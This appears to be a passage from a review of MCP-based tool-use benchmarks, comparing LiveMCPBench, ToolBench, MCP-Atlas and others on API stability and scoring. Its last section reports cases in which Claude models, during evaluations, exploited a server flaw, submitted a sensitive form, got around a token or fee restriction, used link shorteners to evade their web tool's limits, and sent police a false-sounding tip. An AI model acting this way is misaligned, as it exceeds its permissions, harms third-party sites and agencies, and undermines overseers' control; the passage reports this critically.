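Mo and colleagues argue that a toolset built on MCP overcomes the instability of APIs. They cite Guo and colleagues' finding that 55.6% of ToolBench's APIs were no longer available, and contrast this with MCP servers, which developers can install and maintain like software packages.

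The 55.6% figure overstates how many services had failed, partly because it includes parsing errors. These are the failures MCP is best suited to prevent. The other failures depend on the service behind the MCP server.

| What goes wrong | With an MCP server in between |
|---|---|
| A researcher's converter misreads the documentation | Mostly solved, because the server supplies the tool's schema itself |
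| The provider renames a parameter | Solved once someone updates the server, and the client then gets the new schema |
| The service is down or has closed | Unchanged |
| The caller has no key or subscription | Unchanged |
| The caller exceeds a rate limit | Unchanged |
| Nobody maintains the server | A new way to fail, even if the service still works |

In the weather example, the MCP server sends the same request to the same OpenWeather endpoint as a program without MCP would. If the API key is missing, the call still fails, though the server can return a clearer error message. Many MCP servers wrap REST APIs in this way, so they fail when those APIs are down.

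Some MCP tools are much more stable than anything on RapidAPI because they run entirely on the user's own machine. A tool that edits a spreadsheet or draws a chart doesn't depend on a provider, and a container can preserve it for years. Local tools also widen coverage, since ToolBench had no access to a user's files. But their stability comes from running locally, not from MCP, so an ordinary Python function, like those in APIGen, would be stable too.

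LiveMCPBench provides little evidence of stability over time. Mo and colleagues kept only servers that worked without a key and fixed their versions, so the tools were likely to work at the start. The news, weather and stock tools still call outside services, and network timeouts already appear among the failures. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not dealt with long-term maintenance and suggest periodic health checks. A better test would be to call all 527 tools again a year later, as Guo and colleagues did with ToolBench, and count failures separately for local and online tools. If the online tools fail at anything like ToolBench's rate, the protocol will have standardized the format without making the tools more stable.

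### Other benchmarks on MCP servers

Mo and colleagues compare their benchmark with three earlier ones from 2025, MCPBench, MCP-RADAR and MCPEval.

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks | Extra keys needed | Answers change over time | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPBench | 10 | 10 | 911 | Yes | No | Rules |
| MCP-RADAR | 9 | 42 | 300 | No | No | Rules |
| MCPEval | 12 | 77 | 676, written by a model | Yes | Yes | LLM judge |
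| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 95 | No | Yes | LLM judge |

LiveMCPBench also lists MCP-Zero, a collection of 308 servers and 2,797 tools, some of which need keys. MCP-Zero includes no tasks. All of these are far smaller than ToolBench, even though the public marketplaces list thousands of MCP servers.

MCPBench and MCP-RADAR use tasks whose answers stay the same, so a program can check them. MCPEval and LiveMCPBench allow the answers to change, but rely on a judge that is sometimes wrong. Scale AI's MCP-Atlas falls between these approaches. Its judge uses a list of claims written in advance, so its verdicts are reliable only as long as those claims remain true.

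The best models score more than 80% on MCP-Atlas, but those scores aren't comparable with LiveMCPBench's, and not only because the models differ in age. MCP-Atlas gives the model a shortlist of tools for each task, which removes the search that caused half the failures in LiveMCPBench. A high score on MCP-Atlas is good evidence that current models can use MCP tools once they are given the right ones.

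A common format doesn't guarantee useful content either. The empty responses that ToolGate rejected on MCP-Universe could have been perfectly valid MCP messages.

### What live testing costs other people

ToolBench alone contains hundreds of thousands of real API calls to live services whose providers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Most of those calls only retrieved information. A model that can fill in forms or run commands can do more damage, and a standard protocol makes it easier to connect such a model to thousands of services.

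In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several cases on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts one of the cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

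Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the ban covers all these evaluations and will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

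The case of the token or fee matters for API benchmarks because a missing key or an unpaid plan is one of the most common reasons a call fails. A benchmark that gives no credit for stopping at such a barrier rewards a model for getting around it. ToolEval gave credit for giving up, which inflated many scores but avoided this incentive.

Under a ban like Anthropic's, LiveMCPBench's spreadsheet and chart tools would still work, but its news, weather and stock tools would need recorded or simulated responses.
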